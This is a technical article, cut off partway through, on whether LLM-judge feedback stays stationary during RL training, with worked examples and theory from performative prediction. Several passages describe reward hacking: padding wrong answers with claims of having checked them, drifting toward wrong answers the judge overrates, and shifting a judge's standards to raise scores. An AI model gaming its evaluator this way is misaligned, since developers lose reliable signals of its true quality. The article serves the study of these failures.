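# Stationarity assumptions when feedback comes from language model judges

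## What does it mean for a judge's feedback to be stationary?

Developers increasingly train language models on grades from another language model, usually called the judge. The judge grades the answers of the model being trained, and an algorithm adjusts that model to make highly graded answers more likely. Stationarity is the assumption that the judge's grades keep the same meaning as the model being trained changes. The assumption is safe when a program grades answers by comparing a final number with an answer key, because the same answer gets the same verdict throughout training, but this is not guaranteed with a judge.

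Developers use judges because many tasks have no answer key. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of medical consultation and creative writing, where several answers may be good and no rule can sort them. People can do the grading instead, as they do in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that human preferences are expensive to collect and noisy. Judges are cheaper and scale better, but according to the survey, the training target then becomes one model's approximation of what people value, including that model's blind spots.

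### From a score to an update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so the reinforcement learning literature calls it a policy. "Learner" also means this model. The policy with weights $\theta$ produces response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the judge returns a score $r(x,y)$. One training step samples responses, collects their scores and changes $\theta$ to raise the expected score.

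The obstacle is that a sampled string of words has no slope to follow. The policy gradient gets round it with an identity:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\right]$$

$J$ is the expected score. In practice, the algorithm samples responses and shifts the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. The identity relies on stationarity because it holds only if $r$ does not depend on $\theta$.

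Raw scores are a poor training signal because an easy prompt gets high scores whatever the learner does. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead samples several responses to one prompt and compares each response's score with the group's. The advantage of response $i$ is $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Four responses with scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four scores are the same, every advantage is zero and the learner gets no signal from that prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses the share of groups with identical scores as one measure of how useful a judge is for training.

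Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its loss makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen reference model, and has the largest effect on pairs that the learner currently ranks incorrectly. In the online version, the current learner writes both responses and the judge picks the winner, so the judge keeps providing feedback throughout the run. Ties are also a problem here. *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) reports that a judge grading from 1 to 10 gave both responses the same grade in 42.78% of pairs.

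Most methods add a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy's distribution moves from a reference model, usually the learner as it stood before this stage of training. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance. The full objective is the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL term:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

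A large $\beta$ keeps the learner close to its starting point, and a small one lets it travel.

These algorithms need different amounts of constancy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, a method for building scores from rankings, prove that multiplying every score in a group by a positive constant and adding another constant does not change GRPO's advantages. If a judge became harsher by an equal amount on every response to a prompt, the update would therefore stay the same. DPO discards even more information, because it uses only the order within each pair. For both methods, a shift in the judge matters when it changes how responses to the same prompt compare with one another.

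### Three claims inside one assumption

Strictly speaking, a judge's feedback is stationary if the same response to the same prompt gets the same distribution of scores throughout training (fixed scoring). A training run that relies on a judge also needs two properties that this definition doesn't cover. The judge must stay equally accurate when the responses change (steady accuracy), and its verdict must not depend on which model wrote the response (independence from the author).

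Fixed scoring sounds like a property of the judge's weights, but it belongs to the whole scoring procedure. Suppose a judge with frozen weights compares each new response with answers that the current policy wrote, and the score counts the wins. As the learner improves, so do the answers it must beat, and a response of unchanged quality scores lower than it did a week earlier. Wang and colleagues, in the *RRC* paper, write out the gradient for this case:

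$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta r_\theta\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. They call the second the baseline drift term and argue that it "violates the stationarity assumption implicitly required by stochastic gradient ascent". A standard GRPO update computes only the first term, so it follows the gradient of an objective that its own updates change. To make the second term zero, they draw the comparison answers, or anchors, from a fixed reference policy. It is less clear how much the drift hurts performance in practice, since their variant that ranks the current policy's samples against each other finished within about a point of the anchored one on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of open-ended chat.

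A judge's accuracy can change even if it always gives the same answer the same score. Suppose a frozen judge returns 1 for accept and 0 for reject. It accepts every correct answer, 10% of ordinary wrong answers, and 80% of wrong answers that end with a paragraph claiming to have checked the result. The learner is right half the time and adds such a paragraph to 1% of both its right and wrong answers. At this point the judge accepts about 55% of all answers, and its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, is about 11%.

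Suppose that after training every answer includes the paragraph, but the learner is still right half the time. The judge now accepts 90% of answers, and its false-positive rate is 80%. The judge–truth gap, meaning the acceptance rate minus the true accuracy of the answers, has risen from about 5 points to 40. The judge would still treat any given response exactly as it did at the start. Its accuracy has changed because accuracy is an average over responses, and the learner now produces different ones. A rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

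The KL penalty may or may not stop this, depending on $\beta$. A learner that always adds the paragraph, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, from the reference model, which adds the paragraph once in a hundred answers. Always adding it raises the expected score by about 0.35, so the objective rates the padded learner above the unchanged one for any $\beta$ below roughly 0.075. The penalty limits how far the learner's distribution moves from the reference model's, whether or not the move improves the answers.

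According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, a high score goes along with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then moves the policy toward kinds of response that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where surface features come to dominate the score. Testing a judge on a fixed benchmark cannot show whether this has happened, because the benchmark's answers do not change as the policy does. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) makes the same point and instead measures the judge on the policy's own output, logging the true correctness of all 25,600 samples in each run. In those runs, the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. A judge's accuracy can therefore stay steady during training, but confirming this requires checking the policy's current responses.

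A judge's feedback is independent of the author if, for a given prompt and a given level of true quality, the chance of acceptance is the same whoever wrote the response. This can fail even when the judge isn't told who the author is, because models make different mistakes. If the learner and the judge both absorbed the same false date from their training data, the judge will tend to accept the learner's wrong answer and reject a different wrong answer from another model. Independence can fail this way at the first step of training, before anything has changed, and a benchmark whose wrong answers came from other models may not reveal it.

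### What is particular to judges that write their verdicts

Older reward models score responses using a numerical output layer attached to a language model. Generative judges give their verdict as text, often after some written reasoning. Both can be wrong about unfamiliar responses, but generative judges introduce additional complications.

The learner writes part of the judge's input. In the set-up that Zhang and colleagues use, the judge's prompt contains the question, the response and one criterion from a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should do. The judge answers True or False, and True earns the weight attached to that criterion. Because the judge reads the criterion and the response together, wording in the response can affect how it applies the criterion, whereas a rule that extracts a final number ignores the surrounding text. *FairJudge* (2026) lists answer order,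 length and formatting among the features that can sway a verdict without bearing on the content. The developer controls the order and can randomise it, as Wang and colleagues do in *RRC*. Length and formatting are more dangerous in training because the learner controls them, so training can change them.

Judges also sample their verdicts, so the same response can pass on one reading and fail on the next, but according to *FairJudge*, most existing approaches treat the judge as a deterministic mapping from input to verdict. Feedback can be random and still stationary, as long as the distribution of scores for a given response stays fixed. Developers nevertheless try to reduce the noise. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) samples its judge at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favors the most likely output, and some versions in the *RRC* experiments take the majority of eight votes.

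Voting doesn't correct an error that the judge makes consistently, and can make it more frequent. If a judge accepts some wrong answer 80% of the time, a majority of eight independent readings accepts it about 94% of the time. When comparing responses, a judge may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no assignment of single scores can reproduce. *RRC* resolves such cycles by looking for the ranking that agrees with the most votes, so a response's score depends partly on which other responses are in its group.

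Finally, the judge may share weights or training data with the learner. Zhang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the initial policy as the judge, reasoning that language models are often better at telling good answers from bad than at writing good ones. That may be true on average, but it doesn't help when the learner writes a bad answer and the judge fails to recognize it as bad, which is more likely when the two share weights or training data.

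Extra information can make a judge less dependent on what it has memorised. In *Rubric-Grounded RL*, the judge receives the rubric and the source passage, while the learner receives only the question. A reference-free judge lacks this support because it receives the question and the response but no correct answer. Even for the better-informed judge, *Rubric-Grounded RL* reports no independent measurement of agreement with people or with other judges, and it does not treat the judge's reliability as settled.

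### Four ways to arrange the judge and the learner

Which of the three claims is most at risk depends on who changes what during the run.

A frozen judge keeps the same weights, grading prompt and criteria throughout training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains policies against judges built from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, and scores the results separately with the larger gpt-oss-120b. The separate score matters because freezing a judge guarantees only that its scoring stays fixed, and only if it does not compare answers with the learner's current ones. *Grad2Reward* also uses a frozen judge. It describes its method as self-judging, but the copy of the model that grades never changes, a choice made to keep the signal stable. Because that copy and the learner start from the same weights, the judge may still not be independent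 of the learner.

In strict self-judging, the learner's current weights produce both the answer and the grade. Stranges and Yang fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way. The judge writes a critique of what an answer is missing, and the score is the similarity between the numerical representations of the answer and the critique. Their "Moving Judge" uses the current weights, and their "Fixed Judge" uses the frozen reference model. They hypothesized that the Moving Judge would create non-stationary targets, since every update to the writer also updates the critic, but the small difference in win rates between the two was not statistically significant. In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) work with chemical language models and update the judge less often. One copy of the model describes a molecule, and a second copy, frozen for that phase, scores the description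 by how probable the original molecule is given that description. In the iterative version, both copies restart from the improved learner at the next phase and the tasks swap, so scoring is constant within a phase and changes abruptly between phases.

A third arrangement updates the judge on the learner's new outputs, giving up fixed scoring in the hope of preserving accuracy. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) alternates between the learner and a critic that acts as the judge. The learner drafts a response, the critic comments, and the learner revises. The critic earns reward when its comment identifies a real weakness, the learner follows it, and the revision improves the point it addressed. The critic is retrained because advice that helped a weak learner may be useless to a stronger one. Developers can also update the criteria without changing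 the judge's weights. *RuACT* (2026) rewrites rubric items that have become saturated, because an item that returns the same verdict on every response gives GRPO nothing to compare. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, the danger is that the learner and judge settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

All the changes described so far are learner-driven, meaning that the learner's outputs or weights cause them, directly or through the developer's response. Outside change would have happened whatever the learner did, for instance when a provider replaces the model behind an interface or a developer switches judges to save money. In *ARBOR* (2026), a study of search agents, switching the judge from Qwen3-Plus to DeepSeek-V4-Pro lowered the average scores for the same final answers by 0.4 to 1.2 points and did not change the ranking of methods. This was a check after training,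 so no learner had to adapt to the new judge. The averages also don't show whether the two judges disagreed about individual responses to the same prompt, and GRPO and DPO use those individual judgments.

A case from a neighbouring field suggests that small changes during training can matter. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model issued new weights for a supplementary reward while teams of agents were still learning. Training failed, and the paper attributes the failure to the supplement's continual changes, even though the supplement was only about 5% of the main reward.

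## When does learning settle if the feedback responds to the learner?

A model can still settle when its score changes during training. If the learner's changes alter the feedback only slightly, each round of training needs a smaller correction than the last, and the process settles. If they alter it a great deal, each correction can change the feedback enough to require another, and training may never settle. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) locates the boundary between these cases for supervised models whose forecasts change the outcomes they forecast. In one of its examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely.

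### Retraining on data that the model has shaped

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of examples that appears once a model with weights $\theta$ is in use. A developer who notices the shift will usually retrain on the newest data. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on example $z$, each round of retraining computes

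$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right], \qquad z \text{ drawn from } \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The minimisation step uses data from the old model and treats them as fixed. A stable point is a model that this step returns unchanged, so it has the lowest possible loss on the data it brings about. The optimum is the model with the lowest loss when its effect on the data also counts.

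A biased coin shows how the stable point and the optimum can differ. A feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. The model forecasts $\tfrac12 + \theta X$ and its loss is the squared error, so $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the forecast shifts the probability of heads. Retraining on data from a model with weight $\theta$ gives the new weight $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$. The stable point is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, while the optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the stable point is 0.267 and the optimum is 0.4. Retraining from zero gives 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance to 0.267.

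At the stable point, the model forecasts heads with probability 77% when $X$ is +1, and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The optimal model is overconfident, forecasting 90% for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Its average loss is still lower (0.170 against 0.179) because its forecasts make the coin's outcome more predictable. A learner that can influence its judge can similarly raise its score by changing the judge's standard as well as by giving better answers.

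Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point under three conditions:

- The map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive. Moving the weights by a distance $d$ moves the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon d$, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the change in the example or in the weights. (The paper writes this constant as $\beta$.)
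- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upward by at least $\gamma$ everywhere, like a bowl with no flat part.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/L$, the distance to the stable point shrinks by at least a constant factor each round (a linear rate).

The proof compares two models a distance $d$ apart, whose data distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. Smoothness then limits the difference between the slopes of the two retraining losses at any point to $L\varepsilon d$. Strong convexity makes each slope grow by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance from the minimum, so the two minima are at most $L\varepsilon d/\gamma$ apart. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between any two models by at most $\rho = \varepsilon L/\gamma$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, ten rounds shrink any gap to less than a thousandth of its original size, and retraining converges to the same model from every starting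 point.

Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. Take a forecast between 0 and 1 with squared loss, and let the outcome be 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. A forecast of 1 makes the outcome 0, so retraining moves the forecast to 0, which makes the outcome 1, and the forecast alternates forever. There is no stable point, because a tiny change in the forecast near ½ flips the outcome. In another of the paper's examples, retraining fails however weak the model's influence is. The outcome is $\varepsilon\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and the loss is proportional to the outcome times the new weight. This loss has no curvature to limit the size of a correction. Retraining moves any positive $\theta$ to −1 and any negative $\theta$ to 1, so the weight keeps alternating even though 0 is a stable point.

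Developers rarely retrain to the minimum. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining with a single gradient step per round also converges, although their proof needs a lower sensitivity. They also bound the distance between any stable point and any optimum by $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the example. Weak influence therefore keeps the two close, but only as measured by the loss the developer chose.

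### The part of the gradient that standard training leaves out

A policy gradient step resembles retraining because it treats the current scores as fixed. The expected score is the sum of each response's probability times its score, so when both depend on the learner's weights, the product rule adds a second term to the usual policy gradient. Wang and colleagues called this term baseline drift in the case where a response competes with the learner's own answers. It arises for any score that depends on the learner's weights, including a grade the learner gives itself. Standard training code omits the term because it treats the score as a constant when computing the gradient.

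Without the second term, the update may not be the gradient of any function. In a constructed example, a learner has two prompts, A and B, with two possible responses to each. It gives the first response with probability $p$ on A and $q$ on B. The judge shares weights with the learner, so training on one prompt changes the judge's scores on the other. The judge's score for the first response minus its score for the second is $q - 0.5$ on A and $0.5 - p$ on B.

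When $q$ is above one half, $p$ rises. Once $p$ passes one half, $q$ starts to fall, which later makes $p$ fall, and then $q$ rises again. With very small steps and no KL penalty, the pair follows a closed loop. These updates don't climb any fixed objective, because an objective that increased at every step would be higher at the end of the loop than at the start, and both are the same policy. A KL penalty toward an even reference policy pulls the pair inward, so the loop becomes a spiral and learning settles at the centre.

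### A worked example with two responses

Another constructed example, with a single prompt, shows the boundary between settling and not settling. Let $p$ be the probability that the learner gives the first of two responses. The responses are equally good, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. The judge's score for the first response minus its score for the second is $b(p - 0.5)$, where $b$ is the judge's sensitivity to the learner. The judge therefore scores the responses equally when the learner is equally likely to give either.

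When $b$ is positive, the judge comes to favour a response more as the learner produces it more often. This can happen when a learner grades itself, and scoring by majority vote among the learner's own answers also tends to make $b$ positive. When $b$ is negative, common responses lose value, as when a developer retrains the judge to penalise a habit that the learner has picked up.

Each round holds the current score gap fixed and finds the policy with the highest expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives $b(p_t - 0.5) = \beta \ln\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}$, and therefore

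$$p_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(p_t - 0.5)/\beta}}$$

This is the logistic function, whose slope is never more than one quarter. Each round multiplies any difference in $p$ by at most $|b|/(4\beta)$, so learning returns to 0.5 from every starting point if $|b|$ is below $4\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this means $|b|$ below 0.4. The table tracks $p$ from a starting value of 0.6. In the rows marked "half steps", each round moves $p$ halfway to its new optimum.

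| Judge's reaction | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| b = 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| b = −0.8 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| b = −0.8, half steps | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| b = 0.8, half steps | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

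With $b = 0.2$, the learner's lean toward the first response roughly halves each round. With $b = 0.8$, an initial ten-point lean unrelated to quality grows to near-certainty, while a start at $p = 0.4$ ends near 0.02. With $b = -0.8$, every correction overshoots, and $p$ eventually alternates between about 0.98 and 0.02.

Small enough partial steps make the alternation die out. If each round moves $p$ a fraction $a$ of the way to its new optimum, a small departure from 0.5 is multiplied by $1 - a + ab/(4\beta)$. For $b = -0.8$ this equals $1 - 3a$, which stays between −1 and 1 as long as $a$ is below two thirds. For $b = 0.8$ it equals $1 + a$, which is above one for any step size, so partial steps only slow the runaway. GRPO takes many small steps, so self-reinforcement is a greater worry than alternation. Methods that train to completion against one judge before switching to the next are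 more prone to alternation.

A learner can also settle on the worse response. Suppose the second response is better and the judge adds a constant 0.1 in its favour. With $b = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a learner that starts at $p = 0.6$ moves almost entirely to the better response. One that starts at 0.85 settles at about 0.90, so it gives the worse response nine times out of ten.

Restoring the omitted gradient term makes self-reinforcement easier. Suppose the score gap is split evenly, so that the two responses score $b(p-0.5)/2$ and $-b(p-0.5)/2$. The expected score is then $b(p-0.5)^2$. Its slope is $2b(p-0.5)$, twice what the standard update uses, so the limit on a positive $b$ falls from $4\beta$ to $2\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, the standard update returns $p$ to 0.5, but a learner that starts at 0.6 and follows the full gradient ends at about 0.93. It receives a higher score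 because its own shift has made the judge score its usual response higher.

### How far the two-response result carries over

The exponential in the formula comes from the KL penalty, whatever the number of responses. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that a KL-regularised policy step is a multiplicative-weights update, which multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its advantage and rescales the results to sum to one. GRPO has a counterpart to the round-by-round map. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that the learner's probability of success after a GRPO iteration is a function of its probability before, and that if these probabilities converge over successive iterations, their limit is a fixed point of that function. The rewards in that analysis come from a fixed check of correctness, so the learner's current performance can affect its later learning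 through the algorithm even when the scoring doesn't change.

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) studies agents whose preferences respond to one another. In its bound, the difference between two sets of preferences shrinks in proportion to $1/(2\beta_v)$, where $\beta_v$ is an agent's KL weight, so large enough weights guarantee convergence to a single point. The paper also tests individual fixed points using the spectral radius of the update's derivative, the factor by which a small disturbance eventually grows or shrinks per round. A fixed point is stable if this factor is below one and unstable if it is above one. In the two-response example, the factor at 0.5 is $|b|/(4\beta)$.

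That fraction combines the rate $b$ at which the judge's scores react to the policy with the rate at which the policy reacts to the scores, which is at most $1/(4\beta)$. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that a language model's optimal policy can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the reward if several responses are tied for best. Ties are common in reasoning tasks because many derivations reach the same answer. Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the policy random, removes the jumps, but the resulting policy is more random and earns somewhat less reward. A KL penalty also removes the jumps in the two-response example. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy's maximum reaction rate grows without limit, so even a slight dependence of the judge on the learner violates the condition for settling.

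### Reinforcement learning in an environment that reacts

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to sequences of decisions. A reinforcement learning environment consists of a reward function and transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of each next state after an action. In the paper's framework, both can depend on the policy in use, and a policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces.

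Their simplest example has one state and two actions. If the policy takes the worse action with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ for that action and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$ for the better one. Always taking the better action is stable and earns $\tfrac12$ per step. Taking the worse action a quarter of the time earns an average of $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$, because using the worse action more often raises the reward for the better one. A learner can gain in a similar way when a judge compares its responses with its current answers, since a few weak answers make the others look better by comparison.

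To guarantee convergence, Mandal and colleagues add a quadratic penalty of strength $\lambda$ on how often the policy visits each combination of state and action. Repeated optimisation then converges at a linear rate if

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\delta)^4}$$

$S$ is the number of states, $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions, and $\delta$ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. A second theorem covers learners that take one gradient step per round.

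For some problems, the formula requires a much larger $\lambda$ than learning needs to settle. If the two-response example uses the quadratic penalty instead of the KL penalty, and only the first response's score moves, learning settles once $\lambda$ exceeds $|b|/2$, while the formula requires about $17|b|$. A run can therefore violate the theorem's condition and still converge.

For a language model, each state is the text written so far, so $S$ is astronomically large. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, Mandal and Radanović (2024) obtain a bound that depends on the number of features describing a state and action rather than on $S$, but they assume that rewards and transitions are linear in features the learner already knows. A judge's verdict on an essay may be far from linear in any known features.

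Other work aims for the optimum instead of a stable point. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, add entropy regularisation and show that when it outweighs the environment's shift, any policy where the full gradient is zero is optimal. Their algorithm estimates this gradient by trying slightly altered policies and comparing their rewards after the environment has responded. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, prove a version of the policy gradient theorem that includes the policy's effect on its environment, and build an algorithm on it. Their analysis covers softmax policies, which turn numerical outputs into probabilities as language models do.

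The optimum may be the right target for a recommender system, whose users do change in response to it. It is a doubtful target for training on a judge's grades, because the full objective rewards the learner for changing the judge's standards, and the grades are useful only if those standards keep tracking quality.

### Mixtures of models when no single one is stable

The sensitivity condition fails whenever people act on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff had a markedly higher graduation rate than those just above it. Even without such jumps, strong influence can make a stable point hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once $\rho$ is slightly above one,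 finding a stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which probably has no efficient algorithm.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the developer keep several models and draw one at random for each use. They call this mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture generated. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, such as gradient descent when the loss is convex. They prove that an even mixture of the successive models produced by any such algorithm becomes stable, however the data respond.

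The forecasting problem without a stable point does have a stable mixture, split evenly between ½ and a forecast just below it. Its average loss is about ¼, and no constant forecast would do noticeably better on the same data. An even mixture of the forecasts 0 and 1 produces the same balance of outcomes, but it is not stable because its average loss is 1, while a constant forecast of ½ would have lost only ¼ on the same data.

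The drawback is the number of models the developer has to deploy along the way. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce this number to roughly the number of weights times the logarithm of the desired precision, which would still mean billions of deployments for a network with billions of weights. They also prove that if $\rho$ is at most one and the loss is strongly convex and smooth, averaging the weights of the models in their slightly stricter kind of mixture gives a single stable model.

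*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that mixtures of policies achieve less when decisions come in sequence. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would have earned more, on average, in the environments that the mixture produced. Local stability is a weaker requirement that weights each state by how often the policies in the mixture already visit it. Mandal's algorithm reaches local stability in any environment, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, but in some environments no mixture is globally stable.

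The counterexample is a chain of stages, each with two actions, one safe and one that may end the run. The environment has two versions that differ in which action is safe, and the learner always gets the version in which its current policy does worse. Suppose there are twenty stages and the unsafe action fails 20% of the time. A policy that picks at random survives about 12% of runs. If both versions come up equally often, a policy that always takes the same action survives about 51%, because it never fails in one version and almost always fails in the other. Checking local stability does not reveal this gain, because changing the action at a single stage helps in one version as much as it hurts in the other.

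The difference between local and global stability disappears when there is only one step. With more steps, Mandal proves global stability up to a shortfall that depends on how much the transitions can vary, without any condition on how the rewards respond. This result fits single-response training well. The next state is always the existing text plus the chosen word, whatever the judge does, so the transitions never vary and the shortfall is zero. The result fits less well if a critic comments on a draft before the learner revises it, because the comments become part of the text the learner continues, and retraining the critic changes the comments. Mandal's algorithm also updates every state separately using the value of each action there, which is impossible when the states are all possible texts.

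### Which conditions hold for language models?

Strong convexity does not hold for a language model's weights. Mandal and Radanović note that the expected reward is not concave even for simple softmax policies with one parameter per state and action. The KL penalty does supply curvature if we treat the learner as choosing response probabilities directly, which is why the two-response example behaves well. Real learners share weights across prompts, so a change on one prompt affects responses to others, and the guarantee no longer applies.

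The theory also requires the distribution map to stay the same, so that a given model always leads to the same data. Strict self-judging meets this requirement because the current weights determine both the answers and the grades. If a developer retrains the judge on outputs collected throughout the run, the requirement fails, because the judge's verdicts then depend on the learner's history as well as its current weights. Farina and Perdomo extend their mixture result to that case. Changes that the learner did not cause, such as a new judge version, also violate the requirement, and bounds for them depend on how much the feedback changes over time.

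Sensitivity is harder to assess. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that the condition generally fails when developers repeatedly retrain a reward model on the outputs of a policy optimised against it. Its reason is that a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the optimal policy, so convergence at a linear rate is not guaranteed. The argument depends on the policy's reaction, which Xu analyses, so a strong KL or entropy penalty weakens it. With a small penalty or none, the argument stands, but it does not show that training diverges.

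The theory does not determine how strongly a judge reacts to the learner, so this has to be measured. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two-response limit is strict. If the learner's probability of a response rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the score gap may move by no more than 0.04. Stranges and Yang found that a judge with the learner's current weights did about as well as a frozen one. This is compatible with a weak reaction in their runs, but win rates do not measure the reaction. A developer could estimate it by having the judge regrade a fixed set of response pairs at each checkpoint, then dividing the change in each pair's score gap by the change in the learner's preference between the two responses.

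GRPO's scaling can make even a weak reaction from the judge matter. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a noiseless gap of 0.01 between two kinds of response produces the same advantages as a gap of 0.5. The update therefore jumps when the gap changes sign, much like the outcome in the forecasting example that alternated forever. Noise in the verdicts makes this change more gradual, because the standard deviation no longer shrinks with the gap. Averaging many readings of each response removes the noise and makes the change abrupt again.

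The mixture results assume that the developer draws from all the models that training produced, but developers usually release a single late checkpoint, which the results do not cover. Averaging the checkpoints' weights is no substitute, because the proof that the average is stable depends on strong convexity.

With a frozen judge and fixed comparison answers, the scores do not react to the learner. In the two-response example, $b$ is then zero and learning settles after one round. But if the judge gives high scores to some kind of wrong answer, a policy that produces such answers can be stable and optimal, because in the theory a policy's value depends only on the judge's scores.

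## What happens when the judge is frozen and only the learner changes?

Training against a frozen judge can converge, but whether it converges on good answers depends on the judge's errors. Developers usually measure those errors before training, and training then moves the learner toward answers that the judge scores too highly.

The score can rise throughout training while quality rises and then falls, as a constructed example shows. Suppose that 40% of a learner's answers to a prompt are correct, 59% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong in a way that the judge happens to favour. The judge gives these answers scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0 respectively. It looks like a good judge on the learner's starting answers, because it scores a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one 98% of the time.

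The table shows the best policy under a KL penalty, with each starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, as the penalty gets weaker.

| Penalty weight β | KL divergence | Judge's average score | Correct answers | Favoured wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.45 | 40% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 67% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 88% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 84% | 16% |
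| 0.05 | 2.36 | 0.92 | 42% | 58% |
| 0.02 | 4.59 | 1.00 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

At first, the learner's score rises mostly because it stops giving ordinary wrong answers, which are common and score badly. Once those are nearly gone, it can only raise its score further by replacing correct answers with wrong ones that the judge scores higher.

The damage depends on how the judge scores the wrong answers it favours relative to correct ones. If both scored 0.8, the learner would keep giving one favoured wrong answer for every forty correct answers, and its accuracy would approach 98%. But on hard prompts where it started with nine such wrong answers for every correct one, it would end up with an accuracy of about 10% and a nearly perfect score.

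### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall with reward models that output a number. A large reward model stood in for human raters and labelled the data for training smaller ones. As a policy optimised against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the large model's score during reinforcement learning followed

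$$R(d) = d\,(c_1 - c_2 \ln d)$$

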